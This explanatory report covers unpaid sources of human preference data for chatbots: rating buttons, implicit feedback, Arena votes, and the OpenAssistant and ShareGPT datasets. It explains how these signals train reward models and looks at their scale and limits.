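# Unpaid user feedback and volunteer data as sources of human preference signal

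## What counts as unpaid preference signal?

A chat model such as ChatGPT learns what people want partly from their judgments of its answers. Companies pay annotators for much of this work, often hiring them through a data vendor, and give them written guidelines. Users also judge answers, without pay, through a thumbs-up, a vote or an irritated reply, and unpaid volunteers have written and ranked answers for public projects. The companies and research groups behind these products and projects keep the results and use them to train models and decide which models to release.

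Preference signal is any evidence of which model answers people like better. Contracted data consists of judgments or example answers that people produce for pay under written guidelines.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle without vinegar. Answer A gives a method in two sentences: dissolve a spoonful or two of citric acid in a litre of water, boil it, wait twenty minutes and rinse. Answer B is longer and warmer. It congratulates the user on looking after the kettle, explains what limescale is, and then recommends white vinegar. The records below are invented, but real services collect records of each kind.

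| Source | What the collector ends up with |
|---|---|
| Thumbs button in a chat product | The question, answer A, a thumbs-up |
| Vote on Arena, a public site for comparing models | The question, both answers, the names of the two models, "A is better" |
| The user's next message in a chat | The question, answer B, "I said no vinegar" |
| Ranking task in a volunteer project | The question and three replies in order: A, C, B |
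| Conversation on a sharing site | The question, answer B |

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a binary rating of a single answer. The user gives it without seeing an alternative, so a thumbs-up shows that the answer pleased someone, but not that it was better than another answer. Products usually store some context with the rating. For ratings in AI Studio, its site for trying out models, Google says it stores the prompt and response, any uploaded files, the rating, any categories and comments the user added, and which model wrote the response. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documented that in May 2023 ChatGPT offered a text box after either rating. ChatGPT also asked users who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same, which is a comparison rather than a rating of one answer.

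A missing reaction is harder to interpret. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on an answer and leave a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on those reactions, labeling an answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. An answer that a user liked but didn't react to therefore gets the same label as an answer that a user hated.

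An Arena vote is a judgment that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. The site opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. Its founders wanted judgments from a large and changing crowd, and Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they could not expect such a crowd to share one grading scale. Users don't need a shared scale to pick the better of two answers. The user types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. The site shows the models' names after the vote. Users can also choose two named models and vote between them. Under the current rules in Arena's *FAQ*, Arena collects those votes for research, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings.

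Companies run the same kind of comparison inside their own products. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, reproduces two ChatGPT answers so close in content that it is hard to see what choosing one would mean. Lambert also points out that the winner of a comparison need only be better than the alternative. If the kettle user had to choose between answer B and an answer recommending bleach, a vote for B would be good preference data even though B ignored the question.

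The complaint in the next message is implicit feedback, meaning evidence of satisfaction that someone infers from what a user writes or does after an answer, without a rating button. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, work with five kinds. The user may:

- rephrase the request
- point out that the answer is wrong
- point out the error and explain how to fix it
- ask for something that was missing
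- praise the answer

People who label user feedback sometimes disagree about what kind it is. For example, "I said no vinegar" could be read as a rephrasing or a correction. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their agreement score was 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback, but only 0.60 for the exact kind. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

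The complaint also gives a reason, whereas a thumbs-down on answer B doesn't show whether the user disliked the vinegar, the length or the congratulations. But the reason may apply to only one person. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, though nothing was wrong with the recipe. They had a language model sort negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% of the cases as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The vinegar complaint belongs in that group only because the user had ruled out vinegar from the start.

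Actions also count as implicit feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a code editor company, track whether the model's edits stay in the user's code (*Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Han and colleagues mention whether a user continues the conversation and whether they return to the chatbot the next day. These signals take no effort from the user, but they are the hardest to link to a particular answer, because people return to a chatbot, or don't, for many reasons.

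Volunteer rankings come from projects like OpenAssistant, a public effort to build an open training dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers ranked two or more replies to the same message by preference, and how the project merged several volunteers' rankings into one. Ranking is a compact way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of three replies contains three of them (A over B, A over C, B over C). Volunteers also wrote most of the replies and rated messages on five-point scales for qualities such as creativity and politeness.

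### Judgments and conversations

The last row of the table differs from the rest because it contains no judgment of the answers. It is ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. A log of the kettle question would include what the user asked and what the model answered, but not whether the user liked the answer. Someone might post answer B because it was useful, or to show that the chatbot had recommended something the question ruled out.

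Such logs are still valuable for training. LMSYS built *Vicuna* (2023), an early open chat model, from about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. It removed some inappropriate and low-quality samples, then trained an existing model to reproduce the chatbot's side of the rest. Users had supplied the questions and, through ChatGPT, the answers, but any selection for quality came from LMSYS.

The two kinds of data are easy to confuse because one site can produce both. Arena's founders released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations that, according to Chiang and colleagues, contains no preference data and is unsuitable for ranking models. Arena's Direct Mode, in which the user chats with one chosen model, still collects prompts without votes. *WildChat* (2024) is another collection of a million conversations without ratings.

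A long conversation can nevertheless contain unlabeled judgments. Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat message by message and found that more than half of what users wrote in later turns was feedback on the previous answer. A log therefore becomes preference signal once a person or a model has identified the user's reactions in it, which is possible only if the conversation continues past the first answer.

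### How the signal reaches a model

Developers can use conversations directly in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. This method requires answers worth imitating but no judgments. For example, a model trained on the kettle log will learn to recommend vinegar.

Judgments come in at the next stage, reinforcement learning. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes how it does this for ChatGPT after supervised fine-tuning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them with one or more reward signals, and it then updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely. People can't rate every response during training, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that learns from preference signal to score answers in their place.

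To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73. The reward model therefore predicts that about 73 of 100 people would choose A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Any two equal scores would give 50%.

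Training then compares the prediction with the user's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave the chosen answer. If the user chose A, as predicted, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If the user chose B, the penalty is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and the training step raises B's score relative to A's by more than it would have raised A's relative to B's. Over many comparisons, the scores move towards values that reproduce how often people pick one sort of answer over another. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing, so if most users prefer the warm tone of answer B and overlook the vinegar, the reward model will learn to give warm answers higher scores.

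Arena uses the same formula to score models instead of single answers. A vote for answer A counts as a win for the model that wrote it. Two models whose scores differ by 0.4 on this scale should split their votes about 60 to 40.

A lone thumbs-up doesn't fit the formula, because it has no losing answer. Some training methods accept single ratings (Lambert names Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), and a reward model can also predict the rating itself. Han and colleagues took the second approach, training a reward model to estimate the probability that a response will get a heart. They used it alongside a helpfulness model trained on expert annotators' comparisons and a safety model trained on annotators' safety judgments, so the paid and unpaid signals each had a fixed weight in training.

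Preference signal also helps developers decide what to release. Before an update, OpenAI runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product. It then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and usage patterns. Model developers also put unreleased models on Arena under codenames to see how they fare. LMArena has told its users that their preferences have already changed how companies train models and which ones they release. The site has an interest in making that claim, but the testing of codenamed models makes it believable.

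### What "unpaid" means

"Unpaid" describes the contributor's side of the exchange, and it covers at least three arrangements.

Some projects give people free access to models in return for data. *WildChat* offered free use of ChatGPT to people who opted in to the anonymous collection of their transcripts. Arena also lets visitors use models for free. The collector still has to pay to run the models or find someone who will. Arena supports itself by selling evaluations based on its users' votes to model developers and other businesses, but the voters don't receive any of that money.

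Volunteering for a public project is a clearer case of unpaid signal. OpenAssistant's contributors knew their work would go into a public dataset, and they received points and leaderboard places. They also had detailed guidelines, much as paid annotators do, but written instructions alone don't make data contracted.

The most common arrangement is ordinary product use, where the contributor may even be a paying customer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, both free users and subscribers got a system with a router that chooses between a faster and a slower model. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. A subscriber who switches models because the first answer was poor therefore supplies preference signal while paying a monthly fee. Many such users will not think of themselves as contributing anything, which is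 one reason consent is a harder issue here than in a volunteer project.

ShareGPT doesn't fit any of these arrangements well. Its users posted conversations for other people to read, and the Vicuna developers later collected them through the site's public interfaces.

Small rewards blur the line between paid and unpaid feedback. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it ran a feedback contest that gave each winner $500 in credits, but everyone else who sent feedback got nothing. Yupp paid ordinary users, who were not annotators under contract, to compare models' answers. Failory, a startup newsletter, reports that Yupp opened in June 2025, had 1.3 million users, collected millions of preferences a month, and had shut down by March 2026.

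## How many ratings and votes do users give?

Most chatbot answers never get a rating. Han and colleagues report that users of Meta's chatbot leave a heart (a "Love reaction") on about 0.1% of its messages. Large products can still collect many ratings because they handle so many messages, but a small product may need months to collect the same number.

### From messages to ratings

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of a working paper by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. More than 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so each sent about 25 messages a week on average. The working paper covers only consumer accounts, and ChatGPT has grown since, so today's total is almost certainly higher.

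Each message normally gets an answer that the user could rate, but whether they do depends partly on the effort involved. Leaving a heart on an answer from Meta's chatbot takes a long press, and users who never try this may not know the option exists.

Users rated an older Meta chatbot much more often. In August 2022 Meta put BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot, on a public website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed about 2.8 million of its messages from the first fifteen weeks. Users liked 2.3% of them and disliked 2.2%, so about one message in 22 got a rating. The thumbs-up rate alone was more than 20 times the rate Han and colleagues later reported for hearts.

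The two rates measure different things, since a heart is a stronger reaction than a thumbs-up and takes longer to give. BlenderBot's users were also probably more willing to give feedback than someone asking a chatbot a quick question. They were adults in the United States who had come to try a research chatbot, and the analysis covers only those who had agreed to share their conversations.

The rating rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per user, conversation or message. For BlenderBot, the same clicks meant that 31% of users rated something at least once, 19% of conversations contained at least one rating, and only about 4.5% of the bot's messages were rated. The per-message rate is the one to use for estimating how many ratings a given amount of traffic will produce.

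Developers discard some ratings before training. Xu and colleagues labeled a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, usually because the user was being offensive or testing the bot's limits. About a quarter of conversations were adversarial by this measure, and the published rates imply that discarding them all would remove about a fifth of the ratings.

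Rare ratings also make training harder. If only one answer in a thousand has a heart, a reward model can be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart", and it will learn very little. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples. That makes 100,000 positive examples, although some may be duplicates of the same reaction.

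No laboratory seems to publish how many ratings it receives in total through its main chat product. Han and colleagues give a rate for Meta's chatbot but no total, and they removed the numbers from a chart comparing reaction rates across ten versions of the model. BlenderBot 3 is an exception because Meta released its data for research. The full release has more than 155,000 ratings from 353,000 conversations. These figures come from a research chatbot in 2022, so scaling them up to a product like ChatGPT would be a mistake.

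### Who presses the buttons?

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 people in May 2023 about ChatGPT's feedback features. They recruited through social media, online forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys. More than three quarters of respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men.

The sample may reflect who was using ChatGPT in 2023, so it doesn't show that young men press the buttons more often than other people. According to UNU, users aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and about 80% of early adopters had typically masculine names, although the gender gap had closed by mid-2025.

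The survey can't show what share of users leave ratings either. Cooper and Zafiroglu used a screening question to find Prolific respondents who had given feedback, so their sample will contain a far higher share of raters than ChatGPT's users as a whole.

Their main conclusion is that ChatGPT's interface encourages simple, frequent feedback about the model's performance and discourages users from discussing answers with each other or giving feedback as a group. A thumbs button makes frequent feedback easy, but 69% of BlenderBot users never rated anything, which suggests that most people don't use it.

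The people who do respond react to some conversations more than others. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations where users bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing. Users often leave one to end a conversation on a warm note. Even a large collection of hearts therefore overrepresents those conversations.

### How long does it take to collect 100,000 ratings?

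Meta's training set makes 100,000 positive ratings a realistic target. The number of messages needed is

messages = ratings wanted / (rating rate × share of ratings that are usable)

If users rate 0.1% of messages and every rating is usable, collecting 100,000 ratings takes 100 million messages. ChatGPT handled that many in about an hour in mid-2025. A product with a million messages a day would need 100 days.

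This calculation joins figures from two products. The rate is for hearts on Meta's chatbot and the traffic is ChatGPT's, so the result illustrates the scale and is not an estimate of how many ratings OpenAI receives. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumption | Messages needed | ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Product with 1 million messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% rate, all ratings usable | 100 million | 58 minutes | 100 days |
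| 0.1% rate, half the ratings usable | 200 million | 1 hour 55 minutes | 200 days |
| 0.1% rate, only ratings of programming answers wanted | 2.4 billion | 23 hours | 6.5 years |
| 2.26% rate, as for thumbs-up on BlenderBot 3 | 4.4 million | 2.5 minutes | 4.4 days |

The third row uses UNU's figure that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages involve programming. It assumes that the smaller product has the same mix of topics and that programmers leave hearts as often as everyone else. The resulting estimate is probably too high, given where hearts cluster. A small company that wants ratings on one specialized topic could wait years for them. A company of OpenAI's size could collect enough for most such topics in days, provided users who ask about them rate answers at all.

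At the same rate of one heart per thousand answers, a user who sends 25 messages a week will leave a heart about once every 40 weeks.

Fewer ratings are enough for an A/B test, because the company only has to compare two rates. Suppose each of two model versions answers a million messages, the minimum per version in Han and colleagues' test. At 0.1%, the first version gets about 1,000 hearts. If the second gets 1,100, the difference of 100 is about twice what chance alone would typically produce (√(1,000 + 1,100), or about 46). A product with a million messages a day could finish this test in two days. This calculation assumes each heart is independent, so a few users who leave hearts on everything would make the result less certain.

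### How a vote on Arena works

People visit Arena partly to compare models, so judging answers is a bigger part of what they do there. For each prompt, the site draws two anonymous models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), public models typically have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can show new and leading ones more often. At least one model in each pair must already be public.

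After voting, the user can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, both models receive the winning answer as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. The user can vote again after every round, and each vote counts towards the scores.

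A vote total is therefore larger than the number of conversations behind it. In data from April to July 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their session. One session had 118 votes. The number of people is smaller still. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* counted about 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses in the site's first three months, or almost three per address. Repeated votes from one person reflect only that person's taste, so they are weaker evidence of public preference than the same number of votes from different people.

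Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it, and usually more. Separating closely ranked models takes far more votes. On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, 7 points ahead of the next model (Arena, 2026). On the usual scale for such ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a 7-point lead means winning about 51 of every 100 votes that aren't ties. Distinguishing 51% from 50% with the conventional 95% confidence would take nearly 10,000 direct votes between the two models. Arena needs fewer direct votes because it also uses each model's results against all the others.

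### Why Arena's totals differ

Published vote totals for Arena look contradictory. *LMArena*, a company profile by Zhang (2026) for Contrary Research, gives 3.5 million votes by September 2025. Sacra, a private-company research firm, gives 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by June 2026. If both figures describe the same count, votes grew 23-fold in nine months.

LMArena's own figures explain most of the gap. They come from its anniversary post, *Celebrating Community Impact*; its January funding announcement (LMArena, 2026); and the site's leaderboards, including an unofficial copy of *Text Arena* (LMArena, 2025), *Image Edit Arena* (LMArena, 2025), and the March image-editing leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

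| Date | Votes | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | More than 3 million | The site, with no breakdown |
| December 5, 2025 | 4,722,035 | Text |
| December 17, 2025 | 20,129,397 | Image editing |
| January 2026 | 50 million | Text, images, video and other tasks, since May 2025 |
| March 26, 2026 | 24,791,174 | Image editing |
| November 22, 2026 | 9,241,799 | Text |

Zhang's count of 3.5 million votes falls between the first two rows, so it probably covers only text votes, or nearly all votes from a time when most of them were about text. Zhang's figures for the newer parts of the site support this, since leaving those votes out would have made little difference to the total. The web development arena had only about 80,000 votes by March 2025, and the search arena had 7,000 by April.

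Image editing then overtook text, and by mid-December 2025 it had more than four times as many votes. One Google model appeared in 9.4 million of those votes, nearly half. Many of the voters may have come mainly to edit pictures with a popular model for free. Their votes are genuine comparisons but don't show how people judge written answers. Using Arena's overall total to measure the amount of preference signal for chat models would therefore overstate it several times over.

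Text voting has grown much more steadily, by about 12,800 votes a day between December 2025 and November 2026. The pace was almost the same in the most recent counts. Arena (2026) had 9,191,536 text votes on November 18 and added about 50,000 in the next four days. Image editing gained about 47,000 votes a day between December and March.

Text and image editing together account for only about 25 million votes in December, half of the 50 million that LMArena announced a few weeks later. Image generation, video and the other tasks presumably supplied much of the rest. Filtering may also explain part of the gap, since the leaderboards include only votes on anonymous models and LMArena didn't specify in the announcement which votes it counted. LMArena hasn't published a breakdown of the 50 million.

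Sacra's 82 million is consistent with the company's figures. Adding the 50 million to the roughly 3 million from before May 2025 gives about 53 million in January. Reaching 82 million by June would take about 6 million a month, close to the average pace of the previous months.

Arena's conversation totals are much larger than its vote totals because most conversations don't end in a vote. Sacra's figures imply about 12 votes for every 100 conversations. Some of those conversations took place in Direct Mode, which has no voting, but people often skip voting in battles too. By mid-2025 LMArena had shown users tens of millions of pairs of models and received a little over 3 million votes, so at most about 15% of pairs led to a vote. The rate was higher on RepoChat, a small arena for questions about software projects. Zhang reports more than 4,800 votes from about 12,000 battles there, or 40%.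 RepoChat's users had to link to a code repository before asking anything, which may have selected for people willing to study the answers.

The monthly rate is similar. Mexico Business News' *LMArena Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Series A Round* reports about 60 million conversations a month in January 2026. With roughly 6 million votes a month, that is about one vote for every ten conversations. Arena's users are still far more willing to judge answers than the users of an ordinary chat product.

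### How many votes are public?

Arena has released only a small part of what it collects, and the share has fallen as the site has grown. Its first dataset contained 33,000 conversations with votes from April to June 2023, more than 60% of the 53,000 votes from the site's first three months.

In July 2025 LMArena released 140,000 text conversations with votes. The entries include the full text, so researchers can use them to train reward models as well as to study the rankings. Slightly more than half of the recent prompts were in English, and about a quarter involved coding. By January 2026 the company counted 145,000 public battles since May 2025, equal to about 0.3% of the 50 million votes users had cast in that period.

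Other releases add modestly to the public supply. The dataset for Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method of ranking models on individual prompts, has 128,287 items under an open license, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*. Arena has also released the full history of its published leaderboards, which shows how models' scores changed over almost three years, but the scores can't replace the individual votes behind them.

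In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, LMArena said that from July 1, 2025 it would share every vote used for the public leaderboard, along with the models' names. Outsiders could then have reproduced the rankings. In the April 2026 policy, the company promises only "a fraction of the data", though it still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with public data. A fraction is enough to test Arena's statistical method, but not to recompute the current scores. Developers who test unreleased models on the site receive conversation data from those tests that other researchers don't see.

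Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that the site shares some of their feedback with model developers, so voters can learn this without reading a policy document. LMArena argues that unpaid votes are high in quality because people cast them out of genuine interest. That may be true of many voters, but free access to expensive models is also a reason to visit, and people who come for that may not think hard about their votes.

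### How Arena earns money from votes

Arena began as a university project with academic funding and sponsors, and started selling evaluations in September 2025. Sacra reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts their evaluations use, so Arena earns more when developers test more models.

Arena's annualized revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, was $30 million in December 2025. By June 2026 it had reached $100 million, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026) reported that the company raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

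If users cast about 6 million votes a month, or 72 million a year, this $100 million in revenue comes to roughly $1.40 per vote. That figure is not a market price, because customers buy whole evaluations and many votes are not part of any paid evaluation. It is also not profit, because Arena pays for the models that its 10 million monthly visitors use for free.

Sacra reports that Arena also uses millions of the votes to train Max, a commercial product that chooses which model should answer each prompt.

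## What did volunteers contribute to OpenAssistant and ShareGPT?

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both the prompts and the chatbot's replies, checked each other's messages and ranked the replies, whereas Arena's visitors write prompts and vote on answers written by models. The project began in January 2023 under LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open AI datasets, and aimed to build an open alternative to ChatGPT. Contributing to ShareGPT took far less work, since users only pressed a button to turn a ChatGPT conversation into a link. Researchers trained some of the first open chat models on data from both.

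### How a conversation grew

OpenAssistant stored conversations as trees. A tree starts with one prompt, each message can have several replies, and any path down from the prompt reads as an ordinary conversation. Volunteers did single tasks on the website and never had to write a whole conversation, so the project kept whatever they had finished even if they never came back.

For the kettle question, the work would have gone roughly like this:

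1. A volunteer writes the question.
2. Other volunteers check it for spam and unsuitable content.
3. The question enters a lottery. Writing prompts was so popular that the project could continue only some of them.
4. Volunteers playing the assistant write competing replies, looking things up where necessary.
5. Others label each reply. They flag spam and rule violations, such as hate speech or personal information, and rate qualities such as helpfulness.
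6. A volunteer playing the user writes a follow-up, and the tree grows until it reaches a set size.
7. Several volunteers independently rank the competing replies.

The settings changed during collection. Kilcher and colleagues list one version, which set a target of nine messages per tree and required three reviews of each message. A full tree therefore took nine writing tasks and 27 reviews, before any ranking.

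The guidelines told rankers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length and their own beliefs. Rankers were to place a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply but above a wrong one. The guidelines also told volunteers playing the assistant to be concise, but the page where they typed had a progress bar meant to encourage longer messages.

OpenAssistant awarded volunteers points, which helped to control quality. Volunteers earned more for writing a reply as the assistant than for writing a prompt. They gained extra points if other volunteers ranked the reply highly and lost points if others labelled it as spam. A private leaderboard called the "Trollboard" listed the users with the most reports, downvotes and negative labels, which helped a few moderators watch thousands of contributors.

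Copying from ChatGPT was a particular problem because a volunteer could earn points for an answer that took seconds to paste. Moderators banned people they caught and deleted their messages. The project also searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that some copied answers probably remain.

### How to merge rankings that conflict

Volunteers often disagreed about which reply was best, so the project combined their rankings into one using a version of ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman devised in the 1980s. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many people prefer each one. It then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted.

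Suppose seven volunteers rank three replies:

| Ranking, best first | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 |
| B, C, A | 2 |
| C, A, B | 2 |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. No ranking can satisfy all three majorities because they form a cycle. Ranked pairs accepts the two stronger results first, which puts A above B and B above C. It then skips C's win over A, because accepting it would complete the cycle. The merged ranking is A, B, C.

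OpenAssistant usually had fewer rankings and replies to combine. The listed settings required three rankings and allowed at most two replies per message, and with two replies the method is a majority vote. With three rankers and three replies, a circle can arise only if every pair splits 2 to 1. All the results are then equally strong, so the outcome depends on how the method breaks ties.

The merged ranking doesn't show how close the vote was. A reply ranks first whether it won 2 to 1 or 3 to 0, although a 3 to 0 vote is much better evidence of what people like.

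### From 600,000 data points to 11,000 conversations

*OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (Kilcher, 2023) announced a dataset of "over 600k human-generated data points". This number almost certainly combines messages with ratings, since the first release had 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings, or 622,735 in total. About three quarters of these were ratings, and one message could have several.

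The number of usable conversations is much smaller.

| What the count covers | First release |
|---|---|
| Messages and quality ratings together | 622,735 |
| Messages | 161,443 |
| Messages that people submitted | 152,867 |
| Messages in complete trees | 92,365 |
| Conversation trees, including unfinished ones | 66,497 |
| Trees with a single prompt and no reply | 52,159 |
| Complete trees | 10,968 |

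Nearly four in five OpenAssistant conversations were just unanswered questions. Only about one in six conversation trees was complete, meaning that it had all its messages and had been through moderation. The dataset also included 8,576 messages written by models.

Volunteers wrote far more prompts than they answered, probably because a prompt takes a minute to write and a good answer may take half an hour. The unanswered prompts show what people want to ask a chatbot, but they contain no preference signal, and a developer can't use them for supervised fine-tuning without finding answers elsewhere.

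### Who the volunteers were

More than 13,500 people contributed an average of about 11 messages each to OpenAssistant, but a small number of heavy users supplied a large share of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably overrepresents those users' values and interests. They also suspect that some contributors used automated tools to enter text.

In OpenAssistant's survey of its contributors, 89.1% of respondents were male and the median age was 26. The project advertised the survey on its Discord server and got 270 responses, about 2% of contributors. Active members were the most likely to see it and respond, so the survey can't establish that nine in ten volunteers were men, though a heavily male group is plausible for a project that grew out of the open-source machine learning community. If the respondents resemble the heavy users, they may represent the people behind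 most of the data better than a random sample of volunteers would.

Over 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed, but this result has the same weakness, because people who had lost interest were unlikely to be on Discord to answer. Even among these respondents, 41% found the tasks repetitive, and only 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of high quality.

Publicity determined much of the language mix. Spanish was the second most common language, which Kilcher and colleagues attribute to promotion by well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. According to OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, the final collection had 47,513 messages in Spanish, 217 in Bavarian and 14 in Hindi. A volunteer project depends on Hindi speakers choosing to join, while a company could hire them.

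### What the data did for models

Kilcher and colleagues used the data to fine-tune several open base models, which can continue text but have not yet been trained to act as chatbots. Falcon-40B's average score on standard language tests rose from 72.3 to 74.0 after training on only the top-ranked conversations. A fine-tuned version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters scored 68.0, slightly above the 65-billion-parameter version without fine-tuning. Kilcher and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, but Pythia-12B's score fell slightly, from 60.33 to 60.28.

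The Falcon model trained on top-ranked conversations had a higher rating than ChatGPT, 1192 to 1110, when a language model judged their chat answers, but it scored 0.09 on a programming test where ChatGPT scored 0.72. The model seems to have learned from the volunteers' answers to converse in a way that the judge rated highly, without becoming nearly as capable as ChatGPT.

The rankings helped less than Kilcher and colleagues had hoped. The team trained reward models on the rankings and used those models for reinforcement learning. This raised the LLaMA model's chat rating from 979 to 1068 but lowered its programming score from 0.20 to 0.15. OpenAI had reported larger and more uniform gains for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

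Kilcher and colleagues suggest the reason could be that OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers written by people. The reward model learned from those rankings, but during reinforcement learning it had to score answers written by a model. InstructGPT's reward model had learned from rankings of answers by OpenAI's own model.

People and models make different mistakes. The guidelines required rankers to penalize typing errors, missing capitals and poor formatting, so a reward model could learn to predict many rankings from those flaws alone. A fine-tuned chat model rarely omits a capital letter. Its bad answers are more likely to be fluent but wrong, and a reward model that has mostly learned to spot careless typing won't detect those errors. This mechanism is plausible but unproven, and testing it would require rankings of the model's own answers, which the project said it planned to collect.

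### Why the project stopped

Kilcher announced the end of Open Assistant in a video on October 24, 2023. Willison (2023) reports in *4th November 2023* that Kilcher declared victory because other teams had used the dataset, but admitted that the project could no longer justify the effort of running its infrastructure and moderation teams. The project had needed both even though contributions were unpaid. LAION still carries a notice that Open Assistant has concluded.

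The second release covers data up to November 5, 2023. Its 13,854 complete trees, 2,886 more than in the first release, contain 135,174 messages. The full collection has 70,642 trees and 208,584 messages, but 44,550 of the trees still consist of a single prompt.

OpenAssistant gathered about 161,000 messages in its first three months, or roughly 54,000 a month, but only about 47,000 in the next seven, or roughly 7,000 a month. The number of unanswered prompts also fell, so volunteers were working through part of the backlog. The slowdown may partly reflect the project's limits on new conversations. Even so, a developer planning around volunteers shouldn't assume that the initial pace will last.

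### How ShareGPT became training data

ShareGPT was a tool for sharing ChatGPT conversations, not a data collection project. Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released the browser extension in December 2022, days after ChatGPT came out, when people usually shared conversations as screenshots. It turned a conversation into a web page with its own link. People used it more than 4,500 times within a few days, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, an article on Voicebot.ai.

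ShareGPT invited people to share their "wildest" conversations, so the collection was not a random sample of ChatGPT use. It had a page for browsing examples and an API that made it easy for other programs to download conversations from the database in bulk. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes one copy with about 90,000 conversations, scraped through the API before it closed. The developers no longer maintain ShareGPT as of 2024, according to their notice reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

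The most famous model built on ShareGPT conversations was Vicuna, released in March 2023. LMSYS trained it on roughly 70,000 conversations, splitting the longer ones to fit the model's context window. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300. Later versions used about 125,000 conversations.

LMSYS advertised Vicuna as having more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. This claim was based on total scores from GPT-4, which read both models' answers to 80 questions and rated each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. But GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

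The $300 spent on training Vicuna covered computing time but not the answers, which came from a model that OpenAI had already spent heavily to train. ShareGPT's users contributed the questions and decided which conversations to post. Vicuna's success is therefore good evidence that real users' questions make useful training material, but weak evidence that unpaid people can replace paid annotators. LMSYS never released Vicuna's training set, and it limited the demo to non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's terms among others.

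### Which dataset trained better models?

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared 12 public training datasets by fine-tuning the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each. They used a public copy of ShareGPT because LMSYS had kept its data private. They also tried a mixture of seven datasets that included both OpenAssistant and ShareGPT.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | OpenAssistant | ShareGPT | Mixture |
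|---|---|---|---|---|
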